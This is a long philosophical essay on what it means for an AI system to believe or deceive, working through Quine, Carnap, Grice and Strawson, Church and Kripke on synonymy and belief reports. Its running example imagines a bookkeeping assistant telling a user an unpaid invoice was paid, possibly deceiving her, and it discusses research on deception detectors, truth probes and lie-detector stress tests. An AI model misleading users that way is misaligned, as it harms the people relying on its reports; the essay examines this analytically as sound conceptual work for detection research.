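# How to fix the meaning of mental-state terms for AI systems: behavioural and structural criteria

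## What has to be settled before we can say that a machine believes something

Researchers, journalists and regulators often say that an AI system, such as a language model (a neural network that learns from large bodies of text how to produce more of it), believes a statement, deceives a user or understands a question. Philosophers studied the meaning of such sentences long before language models existed, mostly in relation to people and animals, and their answers fall into two groups. The first relies on behaviour, which includes how a system responds to what it encounters and which expressions speakers can swap without making a true sentence false. The second defines mental terms together, by their roles in a theory of how inputs, inner states and actions connect. The choice between these approaches affects what evidence could show that a machine believes something.

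Suppose Dana asks a bookkeeping assistant that runs on a language model whether her company has paid a supplier's invoice. The assistant opens the record, which lists the invoice as unpaid, but replies, "The invoice was paid." Dana believes the reply and sends no money. Afterwards, one colleague says the assistant made a mistake, another says it misled her, and a third says it deceived her.

The colleagues agree about the record, the reply and Dana's false belief, and differ only in the mental states they ascribe to the assistant. "It made a mistake", on its ordinary reading, implies that the assistant took the invoice to be paid. "It misled her" implies that Dana came to believe something false, but leaves open what the assistant believed or intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), philosophers who hold that deception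 must be intentional use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent. Someone who honestly gives the wrong day for a lecture misleads her listener. "It deceived her" implies the most about the assistant. On the traditional definition in the same entry, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, while knowing or believing it to be false, so the assistant must have believed that the invoice was unpaid and intended Dana to think otherwise. A fourth colleague may object that the assistant had no view of the matter and merely produced likely-looking text, but that is also a claim about its mental states.

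Whoever has to repair the assistant needs to know which colleague is right, because improving how it reads records would fix a mistake but not deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that distinguishing strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They consider such claims about current language models difficult at best and, at worst, underdetermined, meaning that the evidence may not favour one over another.

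### The terms, applied to the invoice

"The assistant believes that the invoice was paid" ascribes a propositional attitude, a state directed at a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses the proposition. A can vary while P stays the same. The assistant might believe that the invoice was paid, have its payment as a goal, or suppose that it was paid in order to work out next month's balance. If the invoice was not paid, an assistant that only supposed it was for the forecast has made no mistake. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that finding a proposition in a system is not enough, because the same content plays a very different part as a belief, a goal or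 a supposition.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under a certain condition, whether or not that condition ever occurs. Salt in a sealed jar is disposed to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet. Likewise, the assistant may be disposed to include Dana's invoice if asked to list outstanding bills, even if nobody ever asks. Some of its dispositions may conflict with its reply. For example, it might write "The invoice was paid" to Dana but still transfer the money if she told it to settle every open account.

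The extension of a term is the set of things it is true of. Its intension is the condition a thing must meet for the term to be true of it, in actual and possible cases. Suppose Dana's firm keeps all its paid invoices, and nothing else, in a green folder. "Paid invoice" and "invoice in the green folder" then have the same extension, but a clerk could misfile something tomorrow, so their intensions differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. Until recently, every believer that anyone could confidently point to was an animal with a brain, so a definition of belief as a certain condition of the brain could have fitted all of them. That fit would leave open whether belief requires a brain or the known believers just happened to have one,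 as the paid invoices happen to be in the green folder. A list of known believers therefore cannot show whether the assistant is one too.

Researchers can also look inside the network. As it processes the record and Dana's question, each layer computes long rows of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from these activations. To make one for the assistant, a researcher would run the model on several thousand records, half for paid and half for unpaid invoices, save the activations at one layer, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. She could then apply it to the run in which the assistant answered Dana. An intervention is a change to an input or an activation, made to see what else changes as a result. The researcher might edit the record, or leave it alone and shift the activations from the pattern typical of unpaid invoices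 towards the pattern typical of paid ones. If the reply, the list of outstanding bills and the forecast all change accordingly, the pattern plays a part in producing them.

In a 2023 experiment that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues combined the two tools. They trained a network to play the board game Othello and then trained probes to read the position from its activations, for instance whether a black tile lay on square e4. A probe can pick up a correlation that the network never uses, so the experimenters also changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that suited a white tile.

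### Meaning, evidence and the present state of things

People who argue about belief in machines tend to mix up three questions: what "belief" means, how anyone could find out whether a system has a belief, and whether present systems have any. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) favours the view that the third question is largely empirical. That seems right once we have settled what "belief" means, but there are currently several answers to that question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted, although accounts of deception, intention and agency all build on the notion.

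In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether ascribing belief to a model helps an observer predict what it will do, without settling what belief fundamentally is. They gave language models 500 cases from each of three fields: patients who might need screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player hides a role, and social science experiments with results to forecast. For each case, they made 16 differently worded requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then used some of a model's answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, representing the model's degree of belief, and tested whether that number predicted the other answers.

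For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the results. Smolin and Wilder conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, at least in settings like these. A philosopher who equates having a belief with being predictable in this way can say that these models do hold beliefs, while one who requires a particular kind of inner state can accept all the figures and still decline to say so.

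The same problem arises when researchers intervene inside the network. Chalmers recounts work on GPT-J, a language model, in which researchers located the layer most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and retrained that layer to yield "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". More prompts would show more of what the model does and fails to do, but to decide whether it believes the tower is in Rome, somebody still has to say which responses that belief requires.

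Research on animals shows the risk of not setting criteria in advance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares current studies of "scheming" by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and observers took this for a description she had composed. They had not stated beforehand what would count as language, or what a more mundane explanation would predict. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange.

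### A definition is not a method of detection

A definition of belief states what makes it true that an AI assistant believes, for example, that an invoice was paid. A method of detection gives evidence that the assistant has this belief, but it can be wrong, just as a broken thermometer can show a normal temperature when a patient has a fever.

The word "behavioural" can describe either a definition of belief or the evidence that something has a belief, and these are separate matters. Suppose that belief consists entirely in dispositions to respond. Nobody can put every possible question to the assistant, and some tests would send real money to suppliers. But an engineer who understood the network well enough could work out from its internal structure what it would do in the untried cases. She would be using that structure to establish a fact about the machine's behaviour, a possibility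 that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap illustrated in the 1950s with an imagined robot. Conversely, someone who defines belief by inner states can infer those states from replies, as a mechanic infers a worn bearing from a noise. So a good probe or questionnaire does not by itself support the corresponding definition, structural or behavioural.

Smith and colleagues combine a behavioural definition of belief with structural evidence. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. They add that an explicit inner representation might be sufficient for belief on this account, but is not necessary. The detectors whose prospects they discuss at most length are nevertheless probes on activations. This is consistent with their definition, because internal states can be evidence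 of a fact that is defined by prediction.

Confusing the two can mislead a researcher when she interprets her probe. The probe was trained on records labelled "paid" or "unpaid", and those labels describe invoices. It might classify the records perfectly because the word "unpaid" leaves a trace in the activations of any network that processes it. If the probe then outputs "unpaid" during the reply to Dana, the researcher still needs a premise about what belief is before she can conclude that the assistant believed the invoice was unpaid, and making the probe more accurate would not supply that premise. The problem is worse for deception. Smith and colleagues point out that testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest, and they argue that researchers do not yet have them.

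### The two answers and what they must achieve

On the behavioural answer, the assistant believes that the invoice was paid if it is disposed to respond as though the invoice was paid, over a wide range of actual and possible inputs. Its inner workings matter only because they produce those responses.

On the structural answer, the assistant believes the bill is paid if it is in a state that has the right role in a theory linking inputs, inner states and actions. Part of the theory might be that reading "paid" in a record tends to cause this state, and that the state, together with the goal of settling open bills, leads the assistant to leave the bill alone.

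Either answer has to separate the cases we use the word "belief" to separate, and it is easy to write definitions that don't. If believing something meant outputting it, the assistant would believe whatever it told Dana, so it could not lie. If believing something meant having read it in a record, the assistant would have believed all along that the invoice was unpaid, so it could not have misread the record. Both definitions are precise and easy to check, but each rules out one of the colleagues' descriptions before anyone has examined the assistant.

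A definition may still depart from ordinary usage in some places. Carnap used the term "explication" for a definition that keeps a word's central uses and tidies up the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of redefining "planet", which excluded Pluto, kept the other eight and was much clearer than the old definition. Chalmers expects something similar for AI, where "model" and "goal" may serve in place of "belief" and "desire" without implying that the system has a mind. Losing the distinction between error and deceit would be a more serious departure from ordinary usage than excluding Pluto was.

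The definition must also apply to unfamiliar systems, so it cannot depend on features that human believers merely happen to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about filing deadlines before anyone knows what is inside his head. Philosophers disagree about whether to trust that reaction, but a definition that requires neurons would rule him out for the wrong reason.

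Finally, a definition should not presuppose the term it defines, though this is harder than it seems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes two definitions by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true, and to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Each definition uses the term the other defines, and the first also uses its own term, since it mentions the subject's "other beliefs". Someone who did not know whether the assistant had beliefs or desires could therefore not start with either definition. W. V. Quine made the same demand of the notion of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he thought this notion needed clarification and was therefore unfit to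 clarify anything else.

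## The substitution test and Quine's circularity objection

To define belief is to claim that two expressions have the same meaning. "The assistant believes that the invoice was paid" might mean "the assistant is disposed to respond as though the invoice was paid", or the two sentences might only happen to be true of the same assistants. An old way to tell is to substitute one expression for the other and see whether any true sentence becomes false.

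G. W. Leibniz stated this test in the seventeenth century, in a fragment that appears in English in C. I. Lewis's *A Survey of Symbolic Logic* (1918). Leibniz wrote that two terms are the same if we can substitute either for the other anywhere without changing the truth of any statement (*salva veritate*). His example was "triangle" and "trilateral", a figure with three sides. Every theorem that Euclid proved about triangles still holds if we write "trilateral" instead. "Square" and "equilateral quadrangle" fail the test because a rhombus has four equal sides but need not be a square.

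Leibniz claimed only that his two terms could be swapped in Euclid's theorems without making any of them false. Whether a swap preserves truth depends on which sentences one tests, and Quine's objection starts from this dependence.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951, revised 1961), Quine considered the test as a definition of synonymy, or sameness of meaning. Without exemptions, even his example pair, "bachelor" and "unmarried man", fails the test. A "bachelor of arts" may be a married woman, and "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" is true, while the same sentence about "unmarried man" is false. Quine therefore treated "bachelor of arts", and any word in quotation marks, as a single indivisible word, and allowed no swaps inside words. The test then relies on a prior notion of "word", which he expected to cause its own difficulties. He also set aside poetic quality and mental associations,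 in which no two expressions match exactly, and called the remaining kind of synonymy "cognitive synonymy".

### How synonymy and analyticity were meant to explain each other

Quine wanted an account of synonymy in order to explain analyticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, one that is true solely because of what its words mean. "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic, since its truth also depends on how much money pediatricians have. Many philosophers from Gottlob Frege onwards hoped to show that the truths of logic and mathematics, and much of philosophy, were analytic. A definition of belief that is meant to give the meaning of the word also has to be analytic if it is right.

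Quine divided analytic statements into two classes. The first is logical truths, such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true whatever "man" and "married" mean, as long as "no" and "un-" keep their usual sense. The second includes statements such as "No bachelor is married", which would be false if "bachelor" meant "lawyer". It counts as analytic because we can turn it into the logical truth by replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", so this explanation of analyticity relies on synonymy.

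One can also explain synonymy in terms of analyticity, by saying that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonymous if "All and only bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic. Either explanation would help someone who already understood the notion it starts from, but the two together don't help someone who understands neither notion.

Dictionary definitions don't explain what makes two expressions synonymous, because a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is only reporting that speakers already use the two alike. According to Quine, Carnap's explications, which refine a word's usage, also rely on existing synonymies, because the new definition has to match the old word in the contexts worth preserving. He made an exception for a new symbol introduced purely as an abbreviation, which means the same as the longer expression because someone created it for that purpose, but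 "belief" did not enter English that way.

### Passing the test in a language of three animals

The substitution test seemed to avoid circularity, because it relies only on truth and the swapping of words. In the third section of his essay, Quine asks whether any two expressions that pass the test must be synonymous. He replies that the test has no definite content until we specify a language.

Quine considered a language with predicates, the connectives "not", "and" and "or", and the quantifiers "every" and "some". He thought it adequate for classical mathematics and most of science, so its limitations matter. Suppose it describes a world of three animals.

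| | Has a heart | Has a kidney | Has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | yes | yes | no |
| Hen | yes | yes | yes |
| Jellyfish | no | no | no |

The simplest sentences apply one predicate to one animal. "The dog has a heart" and "the dog has a kidney" have the same truth value, and the same goes for the hen and the jellyfish. The truth value of a compound with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so swapping "heart" and "kidney" cannot change it. The swap cannot change the truth value of a quantified sentence either. "Some animal has a heart and feathers" is true because "it has a heart and feathers" is true of the hen. Replacing "heart" with "kidney" doesn't change which animals the description is true of, so the whole sentence keeps its truth value. Every longer sentence in this language is built by repeating these steps, so the swap cannot change its truth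 value.

"Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" therefore pass the test, although they differ in meaning. Quine calls this kind of language extensional because any two predicates with the same extension are interchangeable in it. Passing the test guarantees that "All and only creatures with a heart are creatures with a kidney" is true, but not that it is analytic. If a fourth animal turned up with a heart and no kidney, the sentence would become false even though no English word had changed its meaning.

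### What "necessarily" adds, and what it assumes

A richer language can tell the pairs apart. Suppose that it contains the word "necessarily", and that putting this word in front of a statement gives a truth only if the statement is analytic. Quine's argument then starts from a sentence nobody would dispute:

- Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors.

If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are interchangeable, we can replace the second "bachelors" and still have a truth:

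- Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men.

Given what "necessarily" means here, this sentence is true only if "All and only bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic, in which case the two expressions are synonymous. So in this language, passing the test is enough for synonymy. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" fail the test, since "Necessarily, all and only creatures with a heart are creatures with a kidney" is false.

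Quine remarks that the argument has an air of hocus-pocus. It depends entirely on the word "necessarily", and he holds that we can understand that word only if we already understand "analytic", which is the term we were trying to explain.

Perhaps we could explain "necessarily" without mentioning meaning, as "true however things might have been". Carnap made this idea precise using state-descriptions, each of which assigns a truth value to each of the simplest sentences in a language. With three animals and the predicates "has a heart" and "has a kidney", there are six such sentences and so 2⁶, or 64, state-descriptions. The predicates agree on all three animals in only 8 of these, so, as we would hope, it is not necessary that they agree.

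The numbers are the same if we replace the animals with three people and the predicates with "is a bachelor" and "is an unmarried man", treating each predicate as simple. In 56 of the 64 state-descriptions, somebody is a bachelor without being an unmarried man, or the reverse. For "All and only bachelors are unmarried men" to count as necessary, we have to rule out those 56, and the obvious reason to rule them out is that the two expressions mean the same. Quine made the objection with a state-description on which John is both a bachelor and married. He added that Carnap was aware of the limitation and had designed the device mainly for work on probability.

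Quine says that the argument from "necessarily" is "not flatly circular, but something like it", and compares it to a closed curve in space. A flatly circular definition would use "synonymous" or "analytic" in its own wording. The substitution test uses neither word, so its definition seems fine when read alone. But the test is strong enough only if we apply it to a language that contains "necessarily", and we need the notion of analyticity to understand that word.

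Quine also considers artificial languages whose rules list their analytic statements. Given such a list for a language L0, we know which statements are analytic-for-L0, but we still do not know what it is for a statement to be analytic for a language, or how this list differs from any other list of true statements.

### Whether a closed family of terms is defective

Carnap answered by trying to tie meaning to how speakers respond. Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, asked what was supposed to be wrong with the circle. They describe "analytic", "synonymous", "necessary", "self-contradictory" and a few others as a family of terms, and say that if we understood any one of them, we could explain the rest. They read Quine as wanting an explanation that uses no member of the family and also states exactly which cases the term covers. They doubt that many words could meet both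 demands. "Morally wrong", "blameworthy" and "breach of moral rules" form a similar family, as do "true", "statement", "fact" and "denial", and few people would call those words senseless.

They also point out what we would lose if there were no sameness of meaning beyond being true of the same things. Anyone who said that "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man", or that "creature with a heart" does not mean the same as "creature with kidneys", would be talking nonsense or making a philosophical mistake. It would be hard to make sense of correct translation. They argue that we would also have to give up the idea that a sentence has a meaning at all, because if sentences had meanings, we could call two of them synonymous when the question "What does it mean?" had the same true answers for both.

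Finally, Grice and Strawson offer an informal way to explain one of the terms in the circle, logical impossibility. Suppose a man says his neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's Theory of Types, a difficult piece of logic. We don't believe him, but we would if the child expounded the theory and answered questions about it. Another man says his neighbour's three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally and that the child is not a freak. Grice and Strawson say we do not understand this man. The contrast between not believing a claim and not understanding it can teach a beginner the difference between natural and logical impossibility without a strict definition.

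Bennett (1958), in *Analytic–Synthetic*, replied that Grice and Strawson's account is still circular. If someone looks out at bright sunshine and says that it is raining too hard to go out, we are bewildered too, although the remark is an ordinary falsehood. To exclude such cases, Grice and Strawson have to say that denying an analytic sentence bewilders anyone who knows what its words mean, whatever else that person knows, and this relies on the notion of meaning again.

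Bennett thought Quine's own work suggested a better approach, which was to rank the sentences we accept by how much else we would have to give up if we rejected them. For example, claims about the temperature of stars depend on a link between temperature and light, that link depends on thermometers, and the use of thermometers depends on a link between temperature and certain sensations. On this account, calling a sentence analytic means that many others depend on it, so the difference between analytic and synthetic sentences is one of degree.

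In *Two Dogmatists*, Pigden agrees with Grice and Strawson that Quine's standards are too strict, but thinks their example of a three-year-old adult fails. The child might belong to an alien species that matures in three years, or be three years old in Jupiter's long years. His more serious complaint is that "analytic" and "synonymous", as philosophers use them, are technical terms whose theory has collapsed. He compares people who still use them to chemists who kept speaking of phlogiston after Lavoisier without explaining how they would handle his results.

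Grice and Strawson seem right that interdefinability alone does not make a term meaningless. This matters for mental terms, since belief and desire are also hard to define without each other. But their case for the analytic–synthetic distinction rests partly on the fact that people who use "analytic" largely agree about new examples as well as the ones they learned from. People do not agree in this way when they apply mental terms to AI systems. Dana's colleagues all speak English and know the same facts, but they still disagree about whether the assistant believed that the invoice was unpaid. For such cases, we need a way to explain "believed" that does not depend on people agreeing about when it applies.

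### What Quine granted to Harman

In *Replies* (1968), a set of answers to his critics, Quine returns to the substitution test when responding to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. He repeats that a suitable necessity operator makes the test sufficient for synonymy, and that this is little help to anyone who hoped to define synonymy.

Quine then granted a parallel point to Robert Kirk. Quine had argued that translation is indeterminate, so that two translators could disagree in their translations yet agree in everything else they were disposed to say in either language. Kirk observed that they would also disagree in English about what a foreign speaker had said. One would say, "She said that a rabbit ran past", and the other would deny it. Quine accepted that he had to widen his exception to cover indirect quotation and reports of propositional attitudes such as belief. But he saw the same near-circularity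 here because, as Harman had pointed out, we can report in English what a foreign speaker says or believes only after we have chosen a way of translating her.

So we can apply the idioms that make the test strong enough only if we have already settled something about meaning. "Believes that" is one of these idioms, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the test to find out what "believes" means.

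A more recent reply separates necessity from analyticity. Saul Kripke argued that some truths are necessary even though we discovered them by investigation, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Gardner (2009), in *Meaning and Interchangeability*, follows him and treats "Fido is necessarily a dog" as a claim about Fido, not about words. If that is right, we can understand "necessarily" without first understanding "analytic", so the substitution test is not circular in the way Quine claimed.

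The test is then too weak again. Pigden gives an example from logic. In a suitable system, the theorems, which are the formulas that follow from the axioms, are necessarily the same formulas as the tautologies, which are true on every row of a truth table. Yet "theorem" and "tautology" differ in meaning, and a student can know that a formula is a tautology without knowing that it is a theorem. Leibniz's own pair has the same problem, since "triangle" is about angles and "trilateral" is about sides. Gardner therefore adds "speaker s believes that" to a language that already has "necessarily", and argues that passing the test in the combined language amounts to synonymy. That may work for "bachelor", but for "belief" it relies on the word we wanted to define.

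### "The model believes p" and "the probe fires on p"

Some research on language models uses probes to identify a model's beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use the activations at a chosen layer to classify statements as true, false or neither. If the probe classifies a statement as true, the model counts as believing it, even if the statement is false. The model counts as disbelieving a statement classified as false, and as suspending belief about one classified as neither.

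This is harmless as a convention for one set of measurements. But suppose someone proposed that "the model believes p" means "the probe fires on p", where firing means classifying p as true. Applying Quine's objection to this proposal extends his argument, because he was writing about words, not neural networks.

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 test statements and an independent way of telling which ones the model believes, and the probe fires on exactly those. "Statement the model believes" and "statement the probe fires on" are then interchangeable in an extensional description of the test set, for the same reason as "heart" and "kidney" among the three animals. The perfect score shows that the two expressions apply to the same statements among these 2,000, but the model may believe another statement on which the probe does not fire, just as an animal may have a heart and no kidney.

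The way researchers select test items can produce this kind of agreement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as a position that its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The experimenters checked for this by sampling five answers to each question, and they discarded questions that the assistant got wrong. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to test whether a probe could recover something the model demonstrably knew while it played a character who said the opposite. But on the remaining questions, the true answer and the assistant's default answer are always the same, so a probe that detected some mark of truth in factual text could score as well as one that detected what the model believes. Separating the two would require questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong.

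*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises a similar worry. It concedes that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and not whether the model believes it. The experimenters trained the probes on plainly true and false statements and then applied them to plausible falsehoods that people of a past era believed. They found some evidence that the model handles such falsehoods distinctively. A probe trained to separate what people of an era believed from what they regarded as false used a direction in the activations almost at right angles to the truth probe's. The two probes therefore picked up different properties, but this does not show that either property is belief.

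Interventions can rule out some accidents. In the Othello experiment, the network's moves changed when researchers altered the pattern that their probe read. If someone did the same with the bookkeeping assistant on thousands of records, and its responses changed to match each time, she would have good evidence that the responses would also be different in untried cases if the pattern were different. Quine's extensional language cannot express this claim, because it leaves out contrary-to-fact conditionals and "necessarily", both of which he called debatable. An experimenter can be less cautious about such conditionals, because she can often bring about the condition and see what happens.

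Two expressions can differ in meaning even if a law guarantees that they apply to the same things. Suppose a law of biology prevented animals from developing either a heart or a kidney without the other. "Has a heart" and "has a kidney" would then apply to the same animals, but the first would still be about an organ that pumps blood and the second about an organ that filters it. Grice and Strawson's test gives the same result for the probe. If an engineer said, "This model believes that the invoice was paid, although the probe doesn't fire", we might doubt her, but we would understand her. We could ask whether the model stores the information at another layer, or whether the probe was badly trained. Bennett's objection makes this test less reliable in hard cases, but this does not seem to be one of them.

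Another, simpler reason to reject the proposal is that the probes in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* are specific to a model and a dataset. If their results fixed the meaning of "believes", the word would mean different things for different models, and something else again when we said that Dana believed the reply. We would have belief-for-this-model and belief-for-that-model but no account of what made them all belief, just as Quine's rulebook gave us only analytic-for-L0.

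A science of AI can probably do without synonymy. Physicists use thermometers without supposing that "temperature" means the height of a column of mercury, and Quine says that for most purposes, being true of the same things is as close to synonymy as we need. A safety engineer needs more, because her probe has to work on inputs nobody has tried, but lawlike agreement would be enough. She might even conclude that the pattern her probe detects is the belief, which would be a discovery about the model and not about the word "belief". Quine would have had some sympathy with this, since he says in his reply to Harman that accepting a sentence is a disposition to assent to it, and that a disposition is a hypothetical state of the internal mechanism.

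However, she can establish a law connecting the probe with belief only if she has a way to identify belief without the probe. If she stipulated that belief is whatever the probe detects, she would have nothing to check the probe against.

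## Swapping words inside reports of belief

Belief reports may seem to let us identify belief without a probe, because replacing a name in a true report with another name for the same thing can make the report false.

Venus is visible before sunrise in some months and after sunset in others, and people named it the Morning Star and the Evening Star before they knew it was one planet. In most sentences, swapping one name for the other does not change whether the sentence is true. If the Morning Star is almost as large as the Earth, so is the Evening Star. But suppose Ana thinks the names belong to two planets. "Ana believes that the Morning Star rises before the sun" is true, while "Ana believes that the Evening Star rises before the sun" may be false. The words after "believes that" form an opaque context, a part of a sentence in which swapping two names for the same thing can change whether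 the sentence is true.

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, illustrated this with a man called Ralph. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and suspects him of being a spy. He also knows vaguely of a grey-haired pillar of the community, Bernard J. Ortcutt, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Ralph doesn't know that they are the same man. Quine considers two reports:

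- Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy.
- Ralph does not believe that the man seen at the beach is a spy.

Both descriptions fit Ortcutt, so if we could swap them, the reports would contradict each other. Quine keeps both reports true by treating "that" as sealing off the words after it, but then neither report relates Ralph to Ortcutt. Yet we want to be able to say that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, which is a much stronger claim than that Ralph believes there are spies.

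Quine therefore added a second form of report, which relates a believer, an attribute and an object, as in "Ralph believes, of Ortcutt, that he is a spy." Ortcutt's name is now outside the that-clause, so any other description of him can replace it without making the report false. It is also true that Ralph believes, of Ortcutt, that he is not a spy. Quine does not take this to mean that Ralph contradicts himself, because it doesn't follow that Ralph believes, of Ortcutt, that he both is and is not a spy.

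Dana's assistant could be in a similar position. Suppose one supplier appears as "Harlow Ltd" on the invoices and as "vendor 88" in the bank records. The assistant tells Dana that it has paid vendor 88 and still owes Harlow Ltd. If we can speak of its beliefs at all, the assistant believes of one company both that it has been paid in full and that it has not. An engineer should look for a missing link between the two names before blaming the assistant's logic.

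### Two uses for a failed swap

Philosophers have used failed swaps both to test words and to learn about believers. Belief reports are a stricter test of words than "necessarily", so Gardner added "speaker s believes that" to his language.

We already know that the two descriptions in Ralph's case fit one man, so the failed swap shows that Ralph thinks of Ortcutt in two ways and has not connected them. Investigating Ralph in this way relies on facts about what the words pick out, whereas using a swap to test the words relies on facts about what people believe.

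Carnap needed a condition under which two sentences express the same belief. Logical equivalence was too weak, because people often miss what follows from what they believe, so he proposed a stricter relation, intensional isomorphism. *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (Church, 1954) restates this relation as a set of permitted steps. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renaming variables or by replacing a single name or predicate with an equivalent one. Two names or predicates are equivalent if the rules of the language guarantee that they apply to the same things. "Every lawyer is rich" and "Every attorney is rich" meet the condition. "No lawyer is not rich" is logically equivalent to both but has a different structure, so it expresses a different belief by this standard.

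Church showed that the condition was still too weak. Let the predicate P be true of a positive whole number n if n is less than 3, and let Q be true of n if there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. P and Q are true of exactly the same numbers, 1 and 2, by Fermat's Last Theorem, which Church assumed and Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Carnap's steps therefore let us swap them. But someone who has never seen the proof might believe that Q is true of some number of which P is false, without believing that P is true of some number of which P is false.

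Church's remedy was to require that the exchanged words be synonymous, and to allow a single word to replace a synonymous phrase. He called the result synonymous isomorphism. To apply it, we must already know which expressions are synonymous, and Church says that the rules of the language must provide this. It therefore cannot help someone who hoped to find the synonyms by swapping words in belief reports, though it may be a good account of when two beliefs are the same.

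### Mates's doubt and Church's translation

Benson Mates had raised a more radical difficulty, that even synonyms might fail the test once one belief report sits inside another. Church presents it with an example of his own, about the Roman consul Marius:

- Whoever believes that Marius's seventh consulate lasted less than a fortnight believes that it lasted less than a fortnight.
- Whoever believes that Marius's seventh consulate lasted less than a fortnight believes that it lasted less than a period of fourteen days.

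Nobody doubts the first sentence. But a philosopher wondering what makes two beliefs the same may well doubt the second, even if she knows what "fortnight" means. So if we put "Nobody doubts that" in front of each sentence, the first result is true and the second is false, although the only difference is that "a period of fourteen days" has replaced "a fortnight". The same argument applies to other synonyms, so hardly any pair would pass the test.

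Church replied that the philosopher misdescribes her own doubt, which is really about English. She doubts whether the longer version of "believes that the seventh consulate of Marius lasted less than a fortnight" is true of everyone the shorter version is true of. To show this, he translated the sentences into German, which has no single word for a fortnight and uses *Zeitraum von vierzehn Tagen*, "period of fourteen days". The two sentences about Marius then become the same German sentence. "Mates doubts the second but does not doubt the first" becomes a contradiction in German, so Church concludes that it cannot be true in English either, "whatever he himself may tell us".

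Church argues that lacking a word for the difference does not show that German cannot express it. He points out that German also has no word for a period of fifty-four days and six hours, and nobody counts this as a gap in what Germans can express.

Whether Mates or Church is right, we can't use the test to identify synonyms. If Mates is right, the test is too strict for any synonyms to pass. If Church is right, synonyms pass, but only because we overrule what the doubter says about her doubt, and we are entitled to overrule her because we already take the two expressions to be synonymous. In a note, Church admits that dictionaries don't settle whether "fortnight" is synonymous with "a period of fourteen days" or with "a period of two weeks", and that he had to decide this arbitrarily or on mere plausibility.

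### Trouble without any substitution

Church's reply assumes that translation never turns a true belief report into a false one. Kripke (1979) raised doubts about that assumption in *A Puzzle about Belief*, where it is one of two principles in his argument. The other is disquotation, the principle that a normal speaker who is not reticent is disposed, on reflection, to assent sincerely to "p" if and only if he believes that p.

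Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears people praise a city called Londres and assents to "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without a dictionary. He assents to "London is not pretty" and refuses to assent to "London is pretty". He never realises that Londres is the city he lives in, so he does not take back anything he accepted in French. The problem arises in four steps.

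1. Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie", so by disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. He assents to "London is not pretty", so by disquotation in English, he believes that London is not pretty.
4. He does not assent to "London is pretty", so by disquotation again, he does not believe that London is pretty.

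Steps 2 and 3 give Pierre contradictory beliefs, though logic would not help him find his error. Steps 2 and 4 are worse, because we contradict ourselves by asserting both. We never replaced one name with another on the ground that both refer to the same city.

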